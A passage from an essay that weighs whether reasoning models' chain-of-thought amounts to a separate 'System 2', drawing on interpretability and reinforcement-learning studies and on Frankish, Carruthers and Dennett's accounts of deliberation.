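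These measures also helped predict how people behave on the same questions, including how often they answer correctly, how long they take and how they move the mouse towards their choice. The predictions were better than those based on the model's final probabilities alone. Some questions therefore seem to be hard for people and networks for similar reasons.

Something like suppression can therefore happen within one forward pass, so finding it in a chain-of-thought wouldn't be evidence of a second system. But it is unclear how much the early preference means. Chicago is mentioned with Illinois more often than Springfield is, and early layers may favour it for that reason, before the network has finished processing the question. The exception that most weakens the comparison with people is logical arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions, the kind of problem that supplied much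 of the evidence for dual-process theory. On these problems, lures delayed the decision but did not produce larger shifts in preference between answers.

### What happens to early answers during the chain?

To tell whether a chain replaces a wrong answer, researchers need to know which answer the model would give before it finishes writing. *Reasoning Theater* uses two methods. In one, a small classifier called a probe predicts the final choice from the network's activations so far. In the other, the researchers cut the chain short and make the model choose immediately.

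On questions that mostly required recall, the model usually kept its first answer. In 215 of 522 chains by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and stayed there. In one of them, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. On the harder questions, where the final answer emerged only gradually, the model may have had no answer at first or may have been leaning towards a different one. There would have been a first answer to suppress only in the second case.

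Sometimes a model clearly replaces its first answer while reasoning. When R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Across the recall questions, steps in which the model reconsidered, went back or had a sudden realization made up 2.0% of the steps in the consistently confident chains and 4.5% in the others. A written "Wait" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. It is unclear whether it causes the change of answer or reports one that has already happened, because which came first differed between models and between sets of questions.

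In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and used another model to find every place where a chain arrived at a possible answer. Over 90% of the passages between one possible answer and the next ended by confirming the earlier answer. Passages that changed a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

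Training on more of this checking raised scores almost entirely by improving first answers. Models trained on chains with six successive answers scored about four points higher than models trained on chains with one, and only 0.3 points of that gain came from later corrections.

The model has often written many steps before it reaches the first answer in these chains, especially on hard problems, and may have corrected several smaller mistakes on the way, so that answer is not an intuition. On the easier benchmarks, the first answer is also nearly always right, which leaves little to correct. The results of Kang and colleagues therefore count against the idea that reasoning models gain mainly by rejecting finished answers, but they leave open whether the early steps reject something the model never writes down.

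Probes could in principle reveal that, but a probe may detect a candidate only because the model is about to write it. The model's activations must contain the candidate's name at that point, whether or not it is the model's choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates the upcoming candidate from the model's choice by training one probe to predict the next candidate in the text and another to predict the final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second only 22.1%, little better than chance. So if a chain on the bat and ball problem considered ten cents and rejected it, a probe that detected ten cents just before the mention might only have picked up the coming words. In Qwen3-8B, however, working on exam questions with reasoning turned on, the final answer was much easier to read from the activations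 than the next candidate.

In the evidence so far, models more often keep their first answer or build up to an answer gradually than overturn a wrong first answer. This fits the serial-computation account better than a theory in which deliberation mainly suppresses first answers. The occasional correction also fits the virtual-system reading. But none of these three studies used problems designed to prompt a tempting wrong answer, where suppression should be most common.

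### Preselected groceries

Halimeh and colleagues used an online grocery experiment to test whether reasoning protects a model from a different kind of lure. In each of six categories, their 3,600 agents chose between two products, and the shop could favour one by preselecting it or labelling it as having the highest customer satisfaction. Each product was favoured for half of the agents, so if this had no influence, they should choose the favoured product 50% of the time.

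The agents kept about 92% of the preselected products with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning. But reasoning made them follow the satisfaction label more often, in 98% of choices instead of 96%. These effects varied widely between models. Reasoning reduced the share of preselected products that Gemini 3.5 Flash kept from 84% to 48%, which is about chance. It raised the share of GPT-5.4-mini's choices that followed the label from 91% to 99%.

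Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both effects from dual-process theory. People tend to accept a preselected option automatically, so deliberation should weaken its influence. A satisfaction rating works only if someone takes it into account, which deliberation encourages. On this view, reasoning changes what influences an agent without making the agent harder to influence. This is more careful than the popular version of the theory, in which System 2 generally corrects System 1.

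The result is only indirect evidence about suppression. The shop had no objectively correct product, so keeping a preselected one was not a mistake, and following a satisfaction rating may be sensible when little else distinguishes two cartons of milk. The experiment also did not show that agents first leaned towards the preselected product and then rejected it. An agent that writes about both products might give more weight to the page's information about them, which would require neither a second mechanism nor many dependent steps. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, at least, the reasoning clearly affected a choice that needed hardly any computation, and added serial computation does not explain that well.

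### Do models give up on very hard puzzles?

Dual-process theories also describe when people stop deliberating, and Gorelik (2025), in *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation*, applies this to reasoning models. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that such models write more as puzzles get harder, up to a point, and then write less, while their accuracy falls to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, the turning point came at seven or eight disks. Gorelik compares this to a 1966 experiment in which Kahneman and Jackson Beatty measured people's pupils while they memorized digits. The pupils widened as the list grew, until it exceeded the number of digits people could remember, which was around seven. Gorelik hypothesizes that models, like people, withdraw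 effort when success seems unlikely, though without conscious control.

The two sevens measure different things. A seventh digit adds one item to remember, but a seventh disk roughly doubles the number of moves, because the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Seven disks need 127 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the fifteen-disk solution would take over 300,000 tokens, more than most models can write in one reply.

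A model's accuracy can collapse even if it doesn't reduce its effort. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes 127 moves without an error 88% of the time, 1,023 moves 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves practically never. If chain-of-thought is added serial computation, we would expect this collapse in a long chain where every step depends on the last.

It doesn't explain why the models wrote less. A limit on reply length doesn't fully explain the drop either, since it began when the list of moves was still fairly short, but the models may have learned to avoid very long lists. Gorelik reports a critique by Alex Lawsen, who found that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the other puzzles had no solution. When the models could give a function that generates the moves instead of listing them, they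 did well on puzzles they had previously failed. This favours an explanation based on length, because the number of disks was the same and only the required output was shorter.

Gorelik accepts these criticisms but takes the shortened lists as further evidence of sensible resource management. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it would then explain both giving up on a difficult problem and declining to write out an easy but tedious solution. One of Gorelik's proposed tests is more specific. If models tire as people do, a rest should restore their performance. A pause can't do this for an ordinary language model with fixed weights, because the next token depends only on the weights and the text so far, and waiting changes neither.

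## Does training for reasoning create a separate mode?

Besides adding steps, reasoning models check results, abandon approaches that aren't working, and eventually stop and give an answer. The serial-computation account explains how a later step can build on an earlier one, but it explains little about what determines which step comes next. In Kahneman and Frederick's theory, System 2 supervises System 1, so this kind of control is the best argument for the separate-mechanism reading. Reinforcement learning could have created a mechanism for it.

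### Steering a model between two styles

If a model has a deliberate mode, its internal activity should look different in that mode. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector with thousands of dimensions. If these vectors differ consistently between careful and hasty reasoning, the difference is a direction in the vector space. Researchers can shift the vectors in that direction while the model writes, a technique called steering, and see whether its reasoning changes.

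Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, did this with four reasoning models. To get examples of both styles, they used a link between the models' opening words and the length of their reasoning. On MATH-500, the shortest chains of a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 tended to open with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". When they made the model open with "To", its replies shrank to less than a fifth of their usual length, and it kept 60% of its accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter version kept 68%, with replies about 30% as long as usual.

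They then extracted the direction in four steps:

1. They collected fast and slow solutions to the same problems and kept the pairs in which both answers were right.
2. They kept the first two steps of each fast solution and cut the slow one to about the same length, so that the direction wouldn't include signs that a solution was ending.
3. They ran both excerpts through the model and, at each layer, subtracted one excerpt's last vector from the other's. For half of the pairs they subtracted slow from fast, and for the other half fast from slow.
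4. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. Since half of the differences pointed one way and half the other, this line ran between slow and fast.

While the model wrote, they changed its vector h at each chosen layer and for every token:

h ← h + α · v

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. Positive values of α made the reasoning terse, and negative values added checking and backtracking. The table shows accuracy and average token count on the 2024 AIME problems.

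| Model | Unchanged | Faster (α = 4) | Slower (α = −4) | Varying α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 7B | 52.5% / 12,500 | 50.4% / 10,900 | 55.4% / 15,100 | 53.8% / 10,900 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 69.2% / 10,700 | 60.8% / 8,000 | 73.8% / 14,300 | 70.7% / 9,300 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.7% / 13,600 | 76.2% / 12,200 | 78.7% / 15,200 | 77.8% / 12,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% / 14,800 | 73.8% / 14,100 | 75.4% / 15,900 | 77.5% / 13,600 |

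In the last column, the strength changes within a reply. The method treats a token as difficult when the early layers' predictions differ sharply from the last layer's. It slows the model down at those tokens and gradually speeds it up elsewhere. Over four benchmarks, this raised accuracy by about 1.3 points on average and used 8.6% fewer tokens. Many of the differences in the table are small, since one point is two or three answers out of 240.

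Steering changes more than the length of the model's reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, the smaller R1 model scored 46.6% with 6,200 tokens. Adding "Wait" to make it continue gave 45.9% with 9,400 tokens, whereas slow steering gave 48.3% with 7,700. How the model uses extra tokens therefore matters, as one would expect if good reasoning requires control as well as more steps.

But both styles are written reasoning. A chain that opens with "To" still works through the problem in order, so the direction separates terse chains from thorough ones. The experiment didn't include direct answers. Steering also shows only that the network represents the style in a way that affects what it writes. Other researchers have found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, but that is little reason to think models have a separate system for refusing.

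### How a model detects that reasoning is off

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a switch. It covers three Qwen3 models, in which an empty reasoning block at the end of the prompt turns reasoning off.

Each layer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. About 90% of the heads in these models give the empty block less than 1% of their attention. Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attend to it most. This moved Qwen3-8B's activity 78% of the way towards its state with reasoning on, measured along the direction that separates the two modes. Doing the same to a random 5% of heads moved it only 3% of the way. So a few dozen heads are largely responsible for keeping the model in its briefer mode.

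However, these heads read a marker. The experiment shows how the model detects that reasoning is off, but not whether different parts of the network do the reasoning when it is on.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the models by reinforcement learning with reasoning off. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and expressions such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply. Before this training, the model scored 74% with reasoning on. The training might have taught the model new skills or brought back behaviour from its reasoning mode.

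To find out, the researchers multiplied the changes that training had made to the weights. At three times the original change, 51% of replies contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although nothing had opened one. The untrained model never wrote this marker in 1,260 replies with reasoning off. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, just below that of the reasoning mode.

They also undid part of the training by setting eight dimensions that separate the two modes, at almost every layer, to their values in the original model. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. Doing the same with the eight dimensions in which activity varies most removed 22%. The reverse swap, which put the trained model's values into the original model, gave it half of the gain.

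These results support the second explanation, that training with reasoning off mostly brings back an existing style. But the exchange that removed 75% of the gain also shortened the replies from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens, so the eight dimensions may matter mainly because they make the model write more. Even the replies of 2,700 tokens are too long to be direct answers, so this experiment, like the steering experiment, compares shorter and longer written reasoning.

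The way the training scores replies may explain the shift. It compares five replies to the same question and gives each an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five rewards

A correct reply gets a weight of 1.79 if the other four are wrong, but only 0.45 if three of the others are also correct. Correct replies to hard questions therefore count for more, and Zhu and colleagues found that these replies resembled the reasoning mode more closely. This weighting can make more careful reasoning common even though the reward depends only on the answer.

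### Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities?

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, may already be able to check a result or go back a step. If so, training for reasoning might only have to teach it when to do so. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this with a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model made from it.

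They first sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes internal activity as a combination of a few learned features. They then trained a vector for each kind that would steer the base model towards it. The hybrid writes a solution as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
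2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activity determines which kind of step is due. The matching vector steers the base model, which then writes the token.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid recovers:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives some of the scores on MATH-500.

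| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
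| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. They recovered 11% for distilled models, which learn from solutions written by a stronger model. Recovery also depended on the kind of step. In tests on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%.

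Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, and that distillation adds new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning is probably somewhat too strong. On the two harder sets of problems, the hybrids of the larger models recovered only 49–60%. The reasoning model also ran throughout, and each disagreement between it and the base model marked a place where the base model was likely to go wrong. Some of what looks like knowing when to check may therefore be knowledge of the particular problem. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors may simply have failed to capture what the distilled models had learned.

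Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast by tracing which attention heads contribute to reasoning before and after training. In Qwen models, distillation and training on written solutions added many heads that kept contributing, while reinforcement learning added few and later dropped many of them. The role of the added heads is less clear. With some of them disabled, one distilled model solved one fewer of 30 AIME problems and another solved four more.

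Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If c out of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the usual estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

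where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Many attempts can reveal abilities that a single attempt usually misses. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them 10% of the time. Training raises its success on one to 100% and lowers it on the other to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) then rises from 10% to 50%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model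 was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues read the chains for the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that one base model solved and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them, so the model wasn't just guessing. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely but adds no fundamentally new ones. A distilled model, by contrast, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

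*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes this. It found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during reinforcement learning. It attributes the falling pass@256 to overtraining, which can hide such gains in the overall figure. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues, arguing that training can destroy rare correct solutions on borderline problems before it can reinforce them.

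However, 256 failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the simpler skills that make them up. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, even though no single step is beyond it. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. One could call this improvement a new ability or a more reliable use of old ones.

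Such training is limited in what it can teach. If all five replies to a question are wrong, they receive the same reward, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task.

Neither side's evidence directly shows whether training creates separate machinery, because a new skill can use the same parts of the network as an old one. But if Yue and colleagues are mostly right, much of what looks like deliberation in these models was available before reasoning training.

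### Can researchers damage one ability and spare the other?

If damaging a model ruined its written reasoning but not its direct answers, that would not be enough to show that written reasoning has its own mechanisms, because written reasoning may just be more fragile. If the damage made every step slightly less reliable, a one-step answer would hardly suffer, but errors would add up over a long chain, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

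If removing one part of a model ruins written reasoning but spares direct answers, written reasoning may just be more fragile. Psychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation. Here, that would mean also finding another part whose removal ruins direct answers but spares written reasoning, since a difference in fragility can't explain both results.

Researchers have found double dissociations of other kinds inside language models. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), changing one set of dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B always changed the colour the model reported, but never the conclusion it drew by applying a rule to that colour. Changing another set changed the conclusion but not the reported colour. The separation was weaker in a second model, Falcon3, where changing the dimensions for the reported colour also changed the conclusion 49% of the time.

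Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a larger division, between kinds of task. They tested six models on 46 tasks involving language and formal, social and physical reasoning. For each task, they disrupted the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to it. Accuracy on other tasks of the same kind fell by 25.9 points on average, compared with 2.5 points on tasks of other kinds. A network can therefore develop specialized parts that nobody designed. But the models had to answer by predicting the next token, so these parts divide the work by subject, not between direct answers and written reasoning.

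Studies of written reasoning have so far found nothing as clear. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) searched a small Qwen model for attention heads that carry information from a chain-of-thought to the answer. They then disabled these heads and tested the model on 32 simple word problems, with and without chain-of-thought, and on the bare equations.

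| Heads disabled | Chain-of-thought | Direct answers | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Those selected for chain-of-thought | 0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Randomly chosen | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Damaging these heads hurt direct answers and equations as well as chain-of-thought, so at least some of the heads are needed for all three tasks. The first column alone is therefore not enough to show that the researchers had found a mechanism specific to written reasoning. Even random damage hurt chain-of-thought badly, as one would expect if it is fragile.

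Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, come closer to finding two mechanisms. They had models count records scattered through a long text. With reasoning off, some heads spread their attention over many records at once. With reasoning on, the models listed the records one by one, and some heads concentrated on the next record to list. Disabling the first group in Qwen3-8B with reasoning off changed its counts by 54.5% on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads. Disabling the second group with reasoning on raised the failure rate of the final counts by 100 percentage points, compared with 36.7 for random heads.

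These results don't yet show a double dissociation, because the researchers report disabling each group only in its own mode. Disabling a group might have made the other mode fail as well.

Even a clean double dissociation on this task would not rule out the serial-computation account, because that account also requires the model to find the next item when it counts one at a time. Shan and colleagues found important parts of the same process with reasoning turned off, when the prompt told the model to list the records.

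Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that Qwen3-8B uses only with reasoning on and found none. The model used mostly the same heads in both modes, but many more with reasoning off. With reasoning off, disabling some of these extra heads raised accuracy on four tests and lowered it on one, so this did not provide the other half of a double dissociation either.

Training can also change one mode with little effect on the other. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with reasoning off scored 68.0% on a Greek language test before training only on written reasoning, and 68.3% afterward. The model could have separate machinery for reasoning, or it could have learned to write differently when the prompt asks for reasoning.

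### A policy for using one mechanism

Current evidence favours a learned policy over a second mechanism. A policy here is a way of choosing what to write next given the text so far, such as another calculation, a check, a new approach or the final answer. The same weights can produce both these choices and the steps themselves. Nobody has yet found a controller that researchers could remove without impairing the model's ability to carry out the steps.

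This fits the virtual-system reading better than a serial-computation account based only on extra steps. The virtual-system reading allows for special parts that start or stop deliberation, and the attention heads that read Qwen3's empty reasoning block are a modest example. It also implies that the order and choice of steps matter, which the results with "Wait" and with randomly chosen steps support. Whether a policy like this counts as a system depends on how "system" is defined.

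The conclusion is less secure for distilled models, where steering the base model recovered little and training added many attention heads. The studies comparing shorter with longer reasoning, or base with reasoning models, also used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Longer reinforcement learning in a larger network could produce mechanisms that these experiments could not have detected.

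## Does using one network throughout rule out a second system?

Using the same weights for direct answers and chain-of-thought doesn't rule out a second system, because one processor can run two different programs. A laptop, for example, runs a chess program and a spreadsheet with the same small set of operations. Whether we count one system or two depends on whether we describe the machine by its operations or by the programs it runs.

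### One function, two procedures

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In *From dual systems to dual function*, Herrmann-Pillath (2019) concludes that two-system theories in behavioural economics fail as causal explanations, and uses Marr's method to replace the two systems with two functions.

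The dual-process readings of chain-of-thought apply at different levels. The functional reading concerns what the two modes achieve, the virtual-system reading concerns the procedures they follow, and the separate-mechanism reading concerns the parts that carry out those procedures. Every token comes from the same kind of forward pass, but that only shows that the modes share parts, so their procedures could still differ.

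Some notation makes this clearer. Let f stand for one forward pass together with the choice of a token. A one-token direct answer y to a question x is

y = f(x)

With a chain of n tokens, the model computes

z₁ = f(x), z₂ = f(x, z₁), …, y = f(x, z₁, …, zₙ)

Chain-of-thought runs the same network at every step, but repeated runs can do things that a single run can't. One run can solve only problems in TC⁰, while Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a polynomial number of runs is enough to solve every problem in P. Similarly, long division divides 4,731 by 19 through a series of steps, none of which completes the division on its own.

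However, the comparison with a laptop doesn't prove that a model has two systems. The chess program and the spreadsheet are separate sets of instructions, and a user can delete one and keep the other. A model's two modes differ only in the text of the input. If different text were enough to make a different system, the model would also have one system for limericks and another for recipes. Anyone who calls chain-of-thought a second system has to explain what unites it apart from its length. Philosophers who think that human deliberation uses the same mechanisms as intuition have suggested some answers.

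### Cycles of inner speech

In a 2009 chapter, *An architecture for dual reasoning*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers explained deliberation through the mental rehearsal of actions, especially speech. Frankish (2013), in *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, builds on this idea. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

1. A person rehearses saying a sentence without saying it aloud, which produces a mental image of its sound.
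2. If the person attends to the image, the brain makes it available to many specialized subsystems at once, a process called global broadcast.
3. The subsystem that understands language gives the sentence a meaning, and the brain broadcasts that too.
4. The other subsystems respond. A question may bring up a memory, and an instruction may lead to a decision.
5. A response becomes the next rehearsed sentence, and the cycle starts again.

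In *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, Carruthers imagines a woman called Jane working on the four-card puzzle. Like most people, she first wants to turn over only the card that the "if" part of the rule mentions. But she habitually reflects, so she pauses, and several memories compete for her attention. The one that wins is of taking a logic course, and she asks herself in inner speech what it taught. Her question can then prompt further memories, as it might if someone else had asked it. Jane doesn't need a part of her mind reserved for logic. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay, similarly describes Type 2 processing as chaining together the outputs of many "subagents" through working memory.

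A language model's loop is much like this. Attention serves as the global broadcast by making each written token available to every later position, and the next pass builds on that token.

The comparison fails in at least two places. First, a model reads back its own tokens even when it answers directly, if the answer is longer than one token, whereas on Carruthers's account an intuition like Jane's first thought needs no inner speech. Reading back tokens is therefore not enough to make a model's processing System 2; the tokens also have to be steps towards an answer. Second, Carruthers sees no sign of a workspace where people think consciously in abstract thoughts rather than sensory images such as inner speech, but a model's stored keys and values can carry partial results that never appear in the text.

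### A virtual system

Frankish (2021), in *Technology and the Human Minds*, gives the fullest version of the virtual-system reading. On this view, Type 2 thinking is something people do on purpose, such as asking themselves a question, drawing a sketch or writing down a sum. Each action gives their automatic processes something new to respond to, in order to break a problem they can't solve by intuition into pieces they can. System 2 is then a set of learned habits for using System 1, and the brain needs no subsystem dedicated to deliberation.

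For Frankish, these actions can be part of Type 2 thinking whether they take place in the head or on paper, and so can pressing calculator keys. This answers one objection to calling chain-of-thought System 2, Gladstone and colleagues' objection that it is an external procedure applied to tokens.

Frankish gives two arguments against a self-contained System 2 in people. First, psychologists who believe in one have listed its components, such as working memory and executive control, but have not explained what does the reasoning. Second, it is hard to see why a general reasoning device would have evolved, because our ancestors faced specific problems and the human brain seems to have grown mainly by adding and improving specialized subsystems. The first argument applies quite well to language models, since the forward pass can do the reasoning at each step. The second doesn't, because developers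 reward models directly for solving many kinds of problems, so training could have produced a general reasoning device even if evolution did not.

If System 1 already holds all the knowledge, it may seem odd that talking to itself should help. Frankish gives three reasons, and each has a parallel in language models:

- **Connection.** Subsystems with no internal link can share information by putting it into words, an idea that Frankish takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In an ordinary transformer, results from late layers can reach early layers only through the text.
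- **Guidance.** People learn which questions to ask themselves. When Venhoff and colleagues chose the kind of step at random, their hybrid models lost most of their advantage.
- **Selection.** A question makes many memories compete, and the winners make related memories more likely to come up next. Gemini named the tenth king of Nepal correctly once its prompt listed facts about the earlier kings.

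Frankish's theory allows deliberation to use a wider range of brain areas than intuition does. The virtual-system reading could therefore still be correct even if a model uses different attention heads when it reasons in writing. It would be harder to defend if some of those heads did the actual reasoning and had no role in direct answers.

The least certain part of the comparison is whether a model's reasoning is purposeful. For Frankish, a Type 2 process consists of intentional actions, which respond to a person's beliefs and desires and belong to the whole person, as singing does but pumping blood does not. A reasoning model's steps respond to the state of the problem, and its training rewarded right answers. Some philosophers would count that as acting for a goal and others would require much more, a disagreement that studying attention heads will not settle.

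Frankish and Carruthers also disagree about whether System 2 has beliefs of its own. Carruthers argues that it has none if it consists only of actions. In a reply, Frankish proposes that it has virtual beliefs, which depend partly on the beliefs of System 1. Similarly, when a model writes "the ball costs five cents", that sentence works somewhat like a belief if later passes depend on it, and is only text otherwise. One could test this by editing the sentence and checking whether the output that follows changes.

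In 2021 Frankish expected that artificial Type 2 thinking would probably require engineers to build creatures with perception, goals and social instincts, which people would then teach to think over a long childhood. Language models instead picked up many of the habits of Type 2 thinking from text in which people had written out their reasoning.

### A serial machine on parallel hardware

Frankish's word "virtual" goes back to Dennett's 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. A virtual machine is one that exists only in the way another machine runs, as when a program makes a new computer behave like an old games console. In *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) reprints a passage that describes the brain as containing many specialist circuits that work in parallel, most of which evolved for tasks like avoiding predators and picking berries. In his account, coalitions of these circuits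 take control one after another, producing a virtual machine that works in series. People build this machine partly from habits of thought they discover for themselves and partly from habits their culture supplies.

A transformer also does a lot of work in parallel, across attention heads and positions, before producing a single token. But Dennett stresses that the brain's seriality isn't hard-wired, whereas a language model's is, whatever it writes. Training determines only whether the sequence of tokens amounts to reasoning. Dennett also denies that the brain has a single, definitive stream of consciousness, whereas a model's reply is one definitive text, even if the network assigned probability to other tokens at every step.

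### Deliberation as a habit

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* models people as language models. It treats fast and slow thinking as short and long chains of thought produced by the same network, following a 2007 proposal by the psychologists William Cunningham and Philip Zelazo. In this model, deliberation is a learned habit of producing long chains when several responses compete.

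This competition has a natural measure, the entropy of the next step, where the sum runs over the possible steps and p is the probability of each:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The entropy is 1 bit when two responses are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when one of them has a probability of 99%. On this theory, people experience high entropy as a feeling of conflict, which a longer chain of thought can resolve.

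The theory also explains some of the main evidence for two systems without assuming that two systems exist. Holding digits in memory impairs deliberation because the digits repeatedly occupy the mind's shared workspace and interrupt the chain. A short, practised response needs the workspace only briefly, so people can still produce it. Even a serial process can become effortless with practice, as when someone who has studied logic draws a familiar inference without thinking about the rule.

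Long chains can also make bias worse. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a gun control supporter who sees figures suggesting that a ban did not reduce crime. The supporter calculates the right ratio, finds it hard to accept, and invents a reason to disregard it. This is a problem for the popular view that System 2 corrects System 1, but not for a theory in which the same habits can shape both long and short chains.

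This is the clearest published statement that deliberation needs no separate system. But the theory assumes from the start that people have something like a language model in their brains, so it isn't independent evidence that people and language models think alike. It also separates two kinds of memory. Rules that people can state explicitly start in one, and practice gradually moves them into the other, the network's weights. Someone could therefore accept a single reasoning process and still believe in two memory systems.

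### Do people have two systems?

Lacking a second system would distinguish models from people only if people have one, which many psychologists doubt. In a 2004 review, Magda Osman argued for a single system in which types of reasoning differ by degree. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich quote them, among other critics, at the start of their defence of dual-process theory.

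A common objection is that the features on the traditional lists don't occur together. Sorensen (2016), in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, takes up the philosopher Richard Samuels's distinction between the claim that mental processes fall into two clusters of features and the claim that a separate system produces each cluster. If the first claim is false, the second is doubtful. Reading Arabic numerals, for instance, is an evolutionarily recent skill, but people judge a number's size automatically, in about a fifth of a second. Some unconscious racial attitudes seem to follow rules, which the lists assign to conscious thought. Sorensen argues that if such mixtures are common, psychologists should consider replacing the two types with features that vary by degree.

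David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They collected many counterexamples and recommended studying each feature separately. Five dual-process theorists, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that this attacked an outdated list and that their own theories depend only on a few defining features, such as the use of working memory. A process that is fast but controlled therefore doesn't refute them. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory less informative. If speed and consciousness are only typical features, we can't be certain which type a process belongs to just because it is slow.

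Wim De Neys, who also signed that reply, has since criticized a different assumption in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023). He calls it exclusivity, the idea that some answers are available only through deliberation. Suppose drawing a red marble wins you a prize, and you can draw from a tray with 1 red marble in 10 or from one with 9 in 100. The small tray gives better odds, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. According to the traditional theory, choosing the small tray requires System 2. But in experiments on such conflicts, people often gave the correct answer at once, though they struggled to justify it until they had time to think.

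De Neys proposes that System 1 produces competing intuitions and monitors how close they are in strength. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two intuitions, on a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty is

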